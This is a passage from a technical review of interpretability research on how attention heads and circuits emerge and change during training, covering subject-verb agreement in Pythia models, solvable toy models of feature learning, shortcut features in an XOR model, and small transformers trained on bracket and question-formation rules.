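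### From two heads to one

The table shows how Pythia 1B carries the subject's number to the verb. Each head's score is the lower of its necessity and sufficiency, in percent. The last column gives the fewest feed-forward neurons at the subject's position that together reach 50% on both measures.

| Step | L15.H7 | L15.H2 | L13.H7 | Neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 42.5 | 48.4 | below 2 | – |
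| 2,000 | 49.4 | 30.7 | below 4 | 555 |
| 5,000 | 51.2 | 24.2 | 11.5 | 83 |
| 8,000 | 42.8 | 18.0 | 21.6 | 42 |
| 18,000 | 24.5 | 15.1 | 41.1 | 21 |
| 50,000 | 8.5 | 13.9 | 54.9 | 41 |
| 143,000 | 3.9 | 14.2 | 67.1 | 31 |

At step 2,000, the model already gets 99% of the pairs right, but L13.H7 is not among its five most important heads. L13.H7 ends up by far the most important, while L15.H7, the most important head early on, hardly matters any more.

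The neuron counts are approximate. Yao and colleagues ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on the gap, tested groups whose sizes were powers of two, and interpolated between the results. The drop from 555 to 83 is far too large to be explained by this approximation, but the difference between 41 and 31 could be.

The neurons that remain are mostly the same ones throughout. All 21 in the set at step 18,000 were among the 42 at step 8,000, and 18 of them are still in the final set. But the head that passes on their output changes. The researchers found this with a method similar to path patching, in which they swapped a neuron's activation with and without letting the change reach a particular head. Early in training, the neurons acted mainly through L15.H7. Later, many acted through both L15.H7 and L13.H7, and by the end most acted through L13.H7.

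The two early heads took the number almost entirely from the subject, but the new route also reads it from the preposition. By the end of training, swapping only what L13.H7 reads from the subject gives a sufficiency of 38%, and swapping only what it reads from the preposition gives 18%. Some earlier part of the network must therefore copy the subject's number onto prepositions like "near", but Yao and colleagues did not identify that part.

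They hypothesise that the early, diffuse circuit helps the later one form. If so, the early heads are building blocks, even though the finished model barely uses them. Testing this would require blocking L15.H7 and L15.H2 during training and checking whether L13.H7 still takes over, as the HAPAX experiment did for copying.

Yao and colleagues also compare the shrinking circuit to grokking, but the comparison doesn't fit the behaviour well, because the early circuit already worked on almost all the test sentences. The shrinkage also doesn't contradict the growth in effective size in fine-tuned BERT, where the model was still gaining the relevant ability.

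### Eighteen neurons and a head

For the final checkpoint of Pythia 1B, Yao and colleagues built a smaller circuit, partly by hand. It contains the attention head L13.H7, ten neurons at the subject, and eight neurons at the last token before the verb. The ten subject neurons respond strongly to plural nouns and barely to singular nouns or other words, so the circuit seems to mark plurals and treat the singular as the default. Of the other eight neurons, three promote the right verb form and five oppose it. Ablating those five increases the agreement gap by about a quarter.

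The circuit's necessity is 78% and its sufficiency is 83%. L13.H7 alone scores 67% and 68%, so the head accounts for most of the circuit's effect, though the subject neurons supply much of what it transports. One direction in the head's 256-dimensional output has about the same effect on agreement as the whole output, and the rest has almost none.

The counts of 555 and 18 neurons can't be compared to show that the circuit shrank, because the first covers only neurons at the subject, while the second includes neurons at the last token and comes from a different selection procedure. The small circuit also leaves out L15.H2, the neurons at the preposition, and the first feed-forward layer, whose removal damages the model's predictions too broadly to be informative.

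Another comparison gives better evidence of the shrinkage. The researchers started with the main heads alone and measured how much adding 1,024 highly ranked neurons increased necessity and sufficiency. At step 2,000, the best 16 neurons accounted for 12% of the gain in necessity and 18% of the gain in sufficiency. By the end of training, the best 16 accounted for 52% and 65%.

The small circuit also works on sentences from Wikipedia, with a necessity of 73% and a sufficiency of 82%, and on sentences with relative clauses. When an adverb comes before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", its sufficiency falls to 42%, although the model's own agreement gap is slightly larger than usual, at 3.70. Other components must contribute to agreement in these sentences. Part of the circuit may therefore be specific to verbs that directly follow a noun, and the full mechanism for agreement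 is larger than 18 neurons and one head.

### Ten seeds, four lasting leaders

The circuits changed more in some runs of Pythia 410M than in others. Each score in brackets is again the lower of the necessity and sufficiency scores. Seeds 3 and 4 are outliers whose loss spiked during training.

| Seed | Neurons needed, step 2,000 | Neurons needed, end | Leading head, step 2,000 | Leading head, end |
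|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 12 | L22.H11 (70%) | L22.H11 (65%) |
| 1 | 462 | 6 | L19.H15 (90%) | L19.H15 (81%) |
| 2 | 345 | 48 | L23.H10 (49%) | L21.H9 (34%) |
| 5 | 477 | 29 | L20.H15 (80%) | L20.H15 (88%) |
| 6 | 569 | 8 | L21.H6 (42%) | L22.H4 (56%) |
| 7 | 473 | 14 | L17.H3 (69%) | L17.H3 (51%) |
| 8 | 467 | 14 | L22.H7 (85%) | L16.H13 (49%) |
| 9 | 472 | 58 | L23.H1 (59%) | L16.H14 (32%) |
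| 3 (outlier) | 491 | 30 | L23.H11 (56%) | L23.H0 (53%) |
| 4 (outlier) | 446 | 255 | L17.H8 (94%) | L22.H6 (71%) |

Every run needed fewer neurons at the end than at step 2,000, though in seeds 2 and 9 the number fell into the twenties and then rose again. All ten models had learned agreement by step 2,000, but the leading head at that step was still the leading head at the end in only four of them, and the three most important heads changed at least partly in every run. Knowing when the ability appears therefore does not identify the heads the model will use for it at the end.

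A head that dominates early may be more likely to keep its lead. In the eight ordinary runs, the four heads that kept their lead all scored at least 69% at step 2,000, and three of the four that lost it scored below 60%. The fourth, in seed 8, scored 85%, so this is at best a tendency.

The new leading head is in an earlier layer than the old one in three runs, a later layer in two and the same layer in one. The shift from the last layer to layer 13 in Pythia 1B is therefore not a general pattern.

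The two outliers show what happens when something disrupts a circuit. In seed 3, the number of neurons needed jumped at around step 83,000 and then fell again. None of the 12 neurons in its set at step 50,000 are in the final set of 30, but its accuracy on agreement did not drop, so tracking accuracy alone would have missed the change. Seed 4 lost much of its ability at around step 123,000 and then relearned it. Its final set has 255 neurons, including only one of the 35 it used at step 50,000. After relearning, its circuit was diffuse, as it had been when the model first learned agreement.

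### A stable algorithm with changing heads

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) had already shown that the heads Pythia uses for a task can change while the steps they carry out stay the same. Its main example is the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. A second group passes this on to name-mover heads, which attend to "Mary" and copy it. Other heads lower the probability of "John".

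For each step, the researchers measured how much of the total effect came from heads of the expected kind. This share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. It stayed fairly level after the circuit formed, in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

Individual heads were less stable. In Pythia 160M, L4.H6 became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. L5.H9 was the main successor head, meaning that it promoted the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". It lost this function near the end of training, just as L11.H0 became stronger at it. Induction heads changed in a similar way, as described earlier.

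Tigges and colleagues reclassified the heads at each checkpoint, so "the same algorithm" means that the model uses the same kinds of heads, even if the individual heads change. By that standard, Pythia 1B's agreement algorithm may not have changed either, since both its early and late heads carry the subject's number to the verb. But Tigges and colleagues tested the algorithm's stability only on the task with the two names, using 70 examples. For agreement, they tracked the model's performance and which components were in the circuit.

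Tigges and colleagues found no consistent trend in circuit size on any of their four tasks, including agreement. This is compatible with the shrinkage that Yao and colleagues report, because Tigges and colleagues counted a whole feed-forward layer as one component, whether the task depended on 500 of its neurons or ten.

A circuit that has been stable for most of training can lose its importance near the end. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) examines the task with the two names in OLMo-2 1B. The circuit's necessity was 50–70% from 9 billion tokens until the end of the main training stage, then fell to 9–13% after a final stage with a different mix of data. The model's accuracy on this task also changed considerably during training, so the result does not clearly show one circuit replacing another while the ability stays constant.

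### Heads that separate word senses

Heads that help a model tell word senses apart also emerge at a predictable time but in less predictable places. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) used phrases such as "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb", in which the first word shows whether "lamb" is meat or an animal. They tested how well the distances between the model's vectors for "lamb" in different sentences predicted people's ratings of how related the meanings were. They also measured how much each head attended from "lamb" to the word before it.

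In nine runs of Pythia 14M, the largest changes in this attention came between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head that ended up with the strongest attention was in layer 3 in about half the runs and in layer 4 in the rest. The timing is therefore little help in finding the head in a new run.

The main version of the model had two such heads, L3.H1 and L3.H2. At every checkpoint, Rivière and Trott set a head's query and key matrices to zero, which stops it from choosing where to attend. Disabling L3.H1 did more harm early in training, and disabling L3.H2 did more harm later. They tentatively call this "passing the baton". In Pythia 410M, which has 16 times as many heads, disabling six of them had a very small effect, and no effect in the layer that performed best.

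The model apparently came to depend more on the head with the simpler rule. When the researchers changed the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb", the earlier head, L3.H1, still attended to "friendly", while the later head, L3.H2, attended mostly to "of", the word just before the noun. We might expect the opposite if models moved from simple rules to more general ones.

This does not show that the model had adopted a shortcut, because the informative word in the ablation sentences always came directly before the noun, so looking one word back was enough. Repeating the ablations with phrases like "friendly sort of lamb" would show whether the model still needed L3.H1 when the simpler rule failed.

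## Solvable models: why simple features are learned first

Nobody can yet calculate when a particular head will emerge in a large language model. Researchers can come closer to this for very small networks trained on artificial tasks, where they know the best possible solution and can sometimes derive how the weights will change. These models help explain why simple features are usually learned first, why a circuit with several parts appears suddenly after a long wait, and when an early feature speeds up or delays a later one.

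### How the number of parts sets the wait

The following calculation is an illustration and does not describe any particular network. Suppose a feature works only if *L* parts of the network line up, and let *u* be how far each part has developed, from nearly 0 at the start to 1 when it is complete. The feature's effect on the output is the product of its parts. Gradient descent changes each part in proportion to how much the loss would fall if that part alone grew a little. This depends on the other *L* − 1 parts, because multiplying a part by nearly zero leaves it with almost no effect. Early in training, each part therefore grows as

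$$\frac{du}{dt} = s\,u^{L-1}$$

where *s* is the signal strength, or how much the finished feature would reduce the loss. With two parts, growth is exponential, and *u* reaches 1 after a time of ln(1/*u*₀)/*s*, where *u*₀ is the starting value. With three parts, it takes (1/*u*₀ − 1)/*s*. The table gives the times for a start at 0.01.

| Parts | Time with *s* = 1 | Time with *s* = 25 |
|---|---|---|
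| 1 | 1.0 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 99 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 5,000 | 200 |

At equal strength, the three-part feature takes about 21 times as long to learn as the two-part one. But a three-part feature with a strength of 25 takes 4.0 units of time, so it is learned before a two-part feature with a strength of 1. The strength advantage it needs depends on the starting point. Being 4 times as strong is enough when starting from 0.1, but it has to be 145 times as strong when starting from 0.001.

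The three-part feature is also learned suddenly. After 90 of its 99 units of time, *u* is still only 0.1, and the rest of its growth happens in the last nine. Induction heads, which depend on two heads in sequence, plausibly show the same delay.

An early feature can change this schedule in two ways. If it has already completed one part of the three-part feature, the other two parts grow like a two-part feature and take 4.6 units instead of 99. But if the early feature already gives the right answer on most examples, there is less loss left to reduce, so *s* falls. If *s* drops from 1 to 0.1 once the two-part feature is complete, the three-part feature takes about 950 units. Whether an early feature helps or hinders a later one depends on which effect is larger.

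### Counting states before transitions

*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) studied a task in which a simple solution and a better one both use the context. The task was to predict the next state of a Markov chain, a random sequence in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. Each training sequence came from a new chain, so the network had to estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself. The networks were mostly transformers with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers, and the chains had two or three states.

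Suppose the sequence so far is A B A B A A B A. The network could predict the next state in three ways:

| Strategy | Evidence it uses | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | None | 0.50 |
| Unigram | B makes up 3 of the 8 states | 0.375 |
| Bigram | B followed A 3 times out of 4 | 0.67 |

The bigram figure comes from the formula

$$p(j \mid i) = \frac{c_{ij} + 1}{N_i + k}$$

where *c*ᵢⱼ is how often state *j* has followed state *i*, *N*ᵢ is the number of transitions from *i*, and *k* is the number of states. Here it gives (3 + 1)/(4 + 2). The extra 1 and *k* reflect the fact that, before seeing any data, every set of transition probabilities is equally likely.

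During training, the networks first made uniform predictions, then came close to the unigram strategy, and then switched quickly to the bigram strategy. The trained network uses a version of the induction circuit in which the second layer attends to every token that followed an earlier copy of the current token, which provides the transition counts.

The network probably learns the unigram strategy first because it only has to learn to copy. Attention is even at the start of training, and a head that attends evenly and copies what it finds produces the frequency of each state. For the bigram strategy, the network also has to learn where to attend in both layers. Edelman and colleagues analysed a simplified version of the network and found that the learning signal for the first layer depends on how close the second layer is to its correct weights. The same kind of dependence between parts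 causes the delay in the illustration.

The same analysis predicts that the first layer will develop a bias towards attending an odd number of tokens back (one, three, five), even though only the previous token is useful. The researchers then found this bias in real transformers. A half-formed previous-token head can therefore be mistaken for another kind of head, and a score that counts only attention to the previous token would make it seem to emerge later than it did.

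To test whether the unigram strategy delays the bigram one, Edelman and colleagues changed the training chains so that counting states no longer helped. For instance, if moving from A to B is as likely as moving from B to A, both states are equally common in the long run, so counting them is useless. Networks trained on the changed chains reached the bigram solution faster, even when tested on the original kind of chain.

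This is good evidence of a delay, but the network may also learn transitions better from the changed chains for reasons unrelated to the unigram strategy. A stricter test would keep the original chains and stop the network from using state frequencies, much as HAPAX removed the reward for copying. Edelman and colleagues say only that the simpler solution "may delay" the better one. Chen and colleagues proposed a similar conflict to explain their suppression experiment in BERT, though there it was unclear which strategy was simpler.

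The unigram strategy is also not a shortcut in the sense used here, because a shortcut works on the training data and counting states predicts poorly even there. The network can therefore always reduce its training loss by learning a better strategy. Language models also have tens of thousands of tokens instead of two or three states, and they can store facts about the language in their weights, whereas in this task every sequence follows new rules. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) adds that the study assumes unlimited data and does not test what happens when the distribution of chains changes.

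### When an easier step helps

In another small model, the easier step was essential. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (Muşat, 2024) studied chains of lookups such as "a = 3. b = a. c = b. c = ?". Each lookup is like one use of an induction head. Each training sequence contained four interleaved chains, with random vectors as symbols.

Muşat trained 64 transformers, with one to eight layers, to give only the final answer after three lookups. All of them failed, with losses that stayed above 0.7. Always answering with the average of the four possible final symbols would give a loss of 0.75, so the models seem to have learned little more than that. Another 64 transformers had to output every intermediate symbol as well. With enough layers, these models learned chains of up to five lookups, and in every run the loss fell for the first lookup before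 the second, and so on.

Muşat tracked the training of one model with 24 layers and one head per layer. Progress was slow for the first 450 passes through the training data, and then an induction circuit appeared abruptly in layers 14 and 21. A head in layer 22 soon began to use this circuit's output for the second lookup, and heads in layers 23 and 24 later extended the chain. The later heads therefore depended on the first circuit.

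The illustration helps explain the difference from the Markov chains. State counts and transition counts are alternative ways to predict the next state, so learning one leaves less to gain from the other. In a chain of lookups, the second lookup needs the result of the first, so learning the first completes some of the parts without reducing the remaining error.

Models that had to output intermediate symbols also received more training signal overall, which weakens the comparison. The failed models trained for only 10,000 updates and might have succeeded with more. A language model isn't explicitly required to give intermediate answers, but ordinary text contains both easy and hard lookups. Muşat suggests that this variety has the same effect, but did not test it on text.

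### A shortcut that suppresses the true feature

Neither of these tasks contains a shortcut. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) adds one to a classic problem. Each input is a list of *d* numbers, each 1 or −1. The label is 1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same (exclusive or, XOR). Neither number alone gives any information about the label. The third number is an easy shortcut that matches the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples.

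They proved that a two-layer network learns the shortcut first and that the shortcut then suppresses the XOR feature. As *d* grows, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut works and 0% where it fails. This holds at a point in training when, without the shortcut, the network would already have learned XOR.

The proof requires small initial weights, large batches of new examples at every update, and a shortcut that almost never fails, with λ shrinking faster than 1/log *d* as the inputs get longer. LaBonte and Muthukumar describe the shortcut's dominance as inevitable under these conditions, but the theorem covers training only until the shortcut dominates and does not rule out that the network learns XOR later.

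The shortcut is learned first in this model mainly because it gets a head start. Early in training, both features grow exponentially at similar rates. But each update also gives the shortcut's weight a constant push from the layer above, and the corresponding push for XOR is smaller by a factor of roughly √*d*, or about 100 with 10,000 inputs. In the illustration, the shortcut is also learned first, but there the reason is that the complex feature follows a slower law of growth.

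Suppression begins once the shortcut is strong. Training gives each example a weight of

$$\psi(-\gamma) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\gamma}}$$

where the margin γ is the network's output multiplied by the correct label. An example that the network has no opinion about has a margin of 0 and a weight of 0.5. At a margin of 3, the weight is under 0.05. As the shortcut grows, the network becomes confident about most examples, and they almost stop contributing to learning. The examples where the shortcut fails keep a high weight, but if they are rare enough they cannot make up for this.

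With a weaker correlation, those examples can stop the shortcut from growing. In simulations with 100 inputs and a larger, fixed λ, the shortcut's weights grew too far and then shrank, and several neurons started to learn XOR around update 500. With a large enough λ, the networks eventually classified both groups of examples correctly. They still retained the shortcut, with some neurons specialising in it and others in XOR, and little overlap between them.

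LaBonte and Muthukumar also derived how long XOR takes to overtake the shortcut in an idealised network with one neuron:

$$\tau^* = \frac{\ln(\sqrt{\gamma^*}/w_0)}{2\lambda(1-\lambda)\gamma^*}, \qquad \gamma^* = \ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

Time here is the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate, counted from when the shortcut has settled at its final strength, and *w*₀ is the size of the XOR weight at that moment. With *w*₀ = 0.01, the formula gives these times:

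| Share of examples where the shortcut fails | Time until XOR overtakes it |
|---|---|
| 40% | 21 |
| 25% | 11 |
| 10% | 13 |
| 1% | 59 |
| 0.1% | 404 |

Starting from 10%, each tenfold cut in counterexamples makes the wait five to seven times longer. This fits Tu and colleagues' explanation that BERT improves so late on HANS because MNLI contains few counterexamples to the word-overlap rule. The longer time at 40% comes from a simplification in the formula, which ties the neuron's output weight to the strength of the shortcut, so a very weak shortcut also slows the learning of XOR.

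The separate groups of neurons resemble Merrill and colleagues' parity network more than BERT, where shortcut and generalising subnetworks share heads. Sharing neurons would not help on the XOR task, because the third number is useless for comparing the first two. The theorem therefore describes a shortcut like a digit in the corner of a photo better than one like word overlap, which a general solution can build on. The network also has no attention heads and, unlike a model in fine-tuning, never trains on the same example twice.

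### How predictive and how available a feature is

Simplicity bias is too imprecise to predict which feature a network will use. In the XOR model, the network prefers a less reliable feature because it is easier to use. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how often it indicates the right label, from its availability, which is how easily the network can extract it from the input.

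They built data with two hidden features and embedded both in inputs of 100 numbers. The core feature predicted the correct label 90% of the time, and the shortcut was never more accurate than that. They could make a feature more available by amplifying it, so that it accounted for more of the variation in the input, or less available by passing it through extra nonlinear transformations that the network would have to undo.

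Because the two features were correlated, even the best possible classifier would use the shortcut somewhat. Hermann and colleagues therefore defined shortcut bias as the network's reliance on the shortcut minus that classifier's reliance on it. When both features were right equally often, networks preferred the more available one. With enough amplification, they preferred the shortcut even when it was less predictive. For example, networks showed a bias when the shortcut was right 85% of the time but amplified 64 times as much as the core feature. Deeper networks had a larger bias, while linear models had almost none.

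The result was similar for images. The researchers drew a circle and a square whose colours encoded the two features, and varied the sizes of the shapes. ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, relied too much on the larger shape, even when its colour was less predictive.

In the growth equation, *s* combines predictivity and amplification, since either one increases how much the loss falls when the network begins to use a feature. The extra transformations are more like additional parts. A head could therefore emerge early because it computes something highly predictive, because its input is easy to read, or because it needs few parts. A feature is a shortcut only if it is available but unreliable outside the training data, and the time at which a head emerges is not enough to distinguish these cases.

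Hermann and colleagues also argue that shortcut bias is an inevitable consequence of nonlinear architectures. Their mathematical argument covers very wide two-layer networks and relies on a small spread in the data and a polynomial approximation to the kernel, the function used in place of the network in the analysis. Their experiments extend the finding to deeper networks and images, but not to language models. The experiments also measure what a trained network relies on, which may not be what it learned first.

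A feature's availability and its correlation with the label may be hard to separate outside data built for the purpose. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured a shortcut's availability in networks and found that it rose as the shortcut became more strongly correlated with the label. This may be partly a matter of definition, because Hermann and colleagues set availability when they generate the data rather than inferring it from the network.

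The same paper tested two shortcut labels in Waterbirds, a set of bird photos with misleading backgrounds. Early in training, the network learned one of them faster than the true label and the other more slowly. The measure of availability could not detect the slower one, and looking only for features that appear early would also miss such a shortcut.

### Heads that start with the same job

The results so far concern features, but a head may change which feature it computes. Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, examined how heads divide the work when a task needs several attention patterns. Each token in their sequences depends on the previous 12 tokens, in three groups of four:

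$$x_t \sim \text{softmax}\Bigl(\sum_{k=1}^{3} A_k \cdot \text{average of group } k\Bigr)$$

The matrix *A*ₖ turns the tokens in group *k* into scores for the next token. The researchers made the matrix for the nearest group the largest, so it has the most influence, and the matrix for the farthest group the smallest. An ideal network would use one head for each group. They trained a transformer with one layer and three heads, which went through these stages:

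| Training step | Heads on the nearest group | Heads on the middle group | Heads on the farthest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 300 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At step 60, the heads also gave a little attention to the middle group. To check that the network's predictions changed in the same order, the researchers trained other networks that could see only the last 4, 8 or 12 tokens. The full network's predictions first resembled those of the 4-token network, then those of the 8-token network, and finally those of the 12-token network.

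All three patterns are equally complex, so strength alone must determine the order in which the network learns them. When the researchers made the groups equally influential, the network learned one pattern first and then the other two together. When they reversed the order of influence, the heads still started together and then separated, so a preference for nearby tokens cannot explain this behavior.

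The heads all learn the same pattern at first because they start out almost identical and therefore receive almost identical gradients. If their attention weights are exactly identical at the start, they never diverge, and the network learns only the strongest pattern. For a simplified version of the task, Yüksel and colleagues proved that identical heads all converge on the strongest pattern, with each of three heads contributing a third of the effect. If the heads start out slightly different, the differences grow until one head switches to the next pattern.

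While that head is moving, it starts to apply the second group's matrix before it has stopped attending to the first group. This adds an error to the output, which the other heads learn to cancel. Ablating the moving head at this stage would remove the error but leave the corrections, and the resulting damage could make the head look more important than it is.

This toy model also suggests another explanation for why the heads that Yin and Steinhardt studied changed from induction heads into function-vector heads. They proposed that induction might be a precursor to the function-vector mechanism. But in the toy model, every head initially moves toward the strongest pattern, and a head can later switch to another, so its early role need not have prepared it for the later one.

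With less training data, the network completed fewer stages before its performance on new sequences stopped improving. With 600 training sequences, it put most of its weight on the two strongest patterns and very little on the third.

The task is much simpler than language. Each head only has to attend to fixed positions, regardless of the tokens there, and the network has a single layer, so no head can use another's output. The proofs simplify the setup further by replacing next-token prediction with a regression task in which the inputs are independent, each group has one position, and the matrices do not overlap. They also assume that the moving head does not return to the first pattern.

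*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) studies a second solvable model, with different data, in which heads also start together and then separate. The network has to find the one token in a sequence that contains a signal, while the other tokens are pure noise. The signal combines several hidden directions, whose weights can vary between sequences. All heads first align with the average signal. Later they separate and learn the directions that vary, starting with the one that varies most. They learn directions of equal strength at the same time.

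The second phase takes longer because the heads start with almost no alignment. In a space with *D* dimensions, a random vector's alignment with any given direction is about 1/√*D*. For *D* = 10,000 this is 0.01, the starting value in the illustration. The alignment has to grow exponentially from there, so the wait in this model is proportional to log *D*. In one example with 10,000 dimensions, the heads began to separate at around time 10, compared with about 1 for the average signal.

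With ordinary softmax attention, the separated heads learned combinations of directions, such as the sum or difference of two, rather than one direction each. Even a clearly specialised head may therefore not compute a single feature that a researcher would name. Sagitova and colleagues note that their network has only one layer and lacks the residual stream and output matrices of a real transformer. It therefore cannot show how specialised heads in different layers would come to depend on each other.

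### Early heads in the middle of the network

Single-layer models cannot show where in a deep network specialisation begins. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) derives approximate formulas for the weights of a multi-layer attention-only transformer during its first training updates, then compares them with a real language model. The formulas combine three statistics of the training text: which tokens follow each other, which tokens are interchangeable because similar words come before them, and which tokens tend to occur earlier in the same text.

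The weights grow at very different rates. After *n* updates with learning rate η, each matrix is approximately a fixed table of text statistics multiplied by one of these factors:

| Weights | Factor | After 5 updates at η = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Output matrix | *n*η | 0.025 |
| Value matrices | ½*n*(*n* − 1)η² | 0.00025 |
| Attention matrices | [3C(*n*,4) + 2C(*n*,3)]η⁴ | 0.00000002 |

Here C(*n*,4) is the number of ways to choose four items from *n*. The fixed tables also differ in size, so the factors are not exact ratios, but they still show why attention starts slowly. The output matrix can immediately learn which token usually follows the current one. The value matrices get a useful gradient only after the output matrix has begun to grow, and the attention matrices get one only after both have begun to grow.

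In a three-layer model trained on short children's stories, the theorem guarantees the approximation for only about five updates at this learning rate, but it held for much longer in practice. Over 100 passes through the data, the similarity between predicted and actual weights never fell below 0.998, where 1 is a perfect match in direction. With a learning rate ten times higher, the similarity was still above 0.7 after 100 passes.

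Im and colleagues then compared individual heads in layers 2, 13 and 24 of the 24-layer Pythia 1.4B with the predicted attention matrix. The heads in layer 2, near the input, were slower to resemble the prediction. The heads in layer 13, in the middle of the network, were the first to differ clearly from one another, which the researchers interpret as specialisation.

The formulas do not explain this order, because they predict the same starting point for every layer. The evidence also covers only three layers of one model. Im and colleagues measured each head's similarity to a table of text statistics, not what the head does. They also gave the model one token at a time, so the measurements do not show how a head behaves in a sentence. Their averages over all the heads in each layer point the other way, because the earlier layers drifted from the predicted statistics first.

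The first agreement heads to emerge in Pythia 1B are both in the last layer, which is more direct evidence that heads formed early in training need not be near the input.

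## Models trained on ambiguous rules: do attention patterns predict generalisation?

The studies of BERT, Pythia and other language models examined a few trained models at a time, so it was hard to tell whether a kind of head goes with a kind of generalisation or the two just happened to occur together. Small transformers for artificial tasks need so little compute that researchers can train hundreds of them. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 models to classify strings of brackets and analysed another 79 that turn statements into questions. All of them solved their training task almost perfectly but gave different answers on unfamiliar inputs. Certain attention patterns helped predict how a model would generalise, yet removing the heads with those patterns did not reliably change the behaviour.

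### Two rules that fit the same data

In the bracket task, a model labels each string true or false. Let *o*(*j*) and *c*(*j*) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets up to position *j* in a string of length *n*. Two rules fit the training data:

$$\text{equal counts:}\quad o(n) = c(n)$$

$$\text{proper nesting:}\quad o(n) = c(n) \ \text{ and } \ o(j) \ge c(j) \text{ for every } j$$

The difference *o*(*j*) − *c*(*j*) is the depth at position *j*. The string `())(` shows how the rules come apart:

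| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | `(` | `)` | `)` | `(` |
| Depth | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The string ends at depth 0, so the equal-count rule labels it true. The closing bracket at position 3 has no matching opening bracket, so the nesting rule labels the string false.

In the training data, every true string is properly nested, such as `(())`, and every false string has unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, such as `()))`. The test set consists of 1,000 strings of a kind absent from training, with equal numbers of each bracket but bad nesting. Li and colleagues score them by the nesting rule, so a model that follows it gets 100% and a model that only compares counts gets 0%.

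Counting brackets is a shallower computation than checking their nesting. If a head attends evenly to the whole string and copies +1 for each opening bracket and −1 for each closing one, it outputs the final depth divided by the length, which is −0.5 for `()))`. To check nesting in a similar way, a model must compute the depth at every position and then look for negative values in a second step.

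The second task is to turn an English statement into a question by moving an auxiliary verb to the front. In training, the model sees pairs like these:

*My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait.*
*Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?*

Here "does" is both the first auxiliary and the auxiliary of the main clause. In the test statements, these are different words. From "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the rule "move the first auxiliary" produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?", and the rule "move the main auxiliary" produces "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?". Training also includes copying statements, some of which have a clause after the subject, so the models have seen this kind of sentence but have never had to turn one into a question.

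The training data for these two tasks, unlike MNLI, contain no counterexamples to the shallow rule, so reducing the training error further does not favour the deeper one.

### Which rules the models learned

Li and colleagues varied the number of layers, the number of heads per layer, the strength of weight decay and the random seed. The table gives some outcomes for the 90 bracket models at each depth.

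| Layers | 0% on the test strings | At least 90% | Judged by the first symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 0 | 18 |
| 2 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 13 | 0 |

One-layer models never learned the nesting rule, and two-layer models favoured it more than three-layer models did. Weight decay pushed two-layer models towards nesting but one-layer and three-layer models towards equal counts, so which rule is "simpler" for a network depends on its architecture.

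Li and colleagues conclude from the way the models' answers cluster that a model either follows a rule completely or doesn't follow it at all. The bracket models only partly support this. Only three of the 270 labelled every test string as the nesting rule requires, and just 53% settled below 20% or above 80% accuracy for the rest of training.

The 79 question models all have six layers with eight heads each and differ essentially only in their random seeds. They form two clusters, one for each rule.

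### Heads that track nesting

Li and colleagues looked for heads related to nesting using only strings like those in training. They examined each head's attention from the end-of-string marker, where the model gives its answer. A position is a violation if its depth is below zero. A head tracks violations in a string if it gives every violation more attention than every non-violating position, or if it gives every violation less. A head is hierarchical if it tracks violations in at least 80% of the strings that contain both kinds of position.

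Most of these heads are of two types, which differ in what they do when the string ends at a depth of zero or more:

| String | Depths | Violation-detecting head attends to | Sign-matching head attends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| `()))` | 1, 0, −1, −2 | Positions 3 and 4 | Positions 3 and 4 |
| `())(((` | 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 2 | Position 3 | Positions 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6 |

A sign-matching head attends more to positions on the same side of zero as the end of the string. Among models with a hierarchical head, 81% had only the sign-matching type, 9% had only the violation-detecting type and 8% had both.

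No model had a hierarchical head in its first layer, presumably because an earlier layer has to compute the depths. This is probably another case of later heads building on earlier ones, although Li and colleagues did not trace the connections.

For the question models, they looked in the first three layers for heads that put more than 20% of their attention on the main auxiliary just before the model writes the question, in at least 80% of training-like sentences. They call these "Main Auxiliary-Detecting" heads. But in those sentences, the main auxiliary is also the first one. A head that attends to the first auxiliary would pass the same test, so passing it doesn't show that a head detects main auxiliaries, despite the name.

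### How well the heads predict the rule

Among the 180 bracket models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head scored above 50% on the test strings. However, 32% of the models that scored above 50% lacked the head, so its absence is a much weaker predictor of a model's score than its presence.

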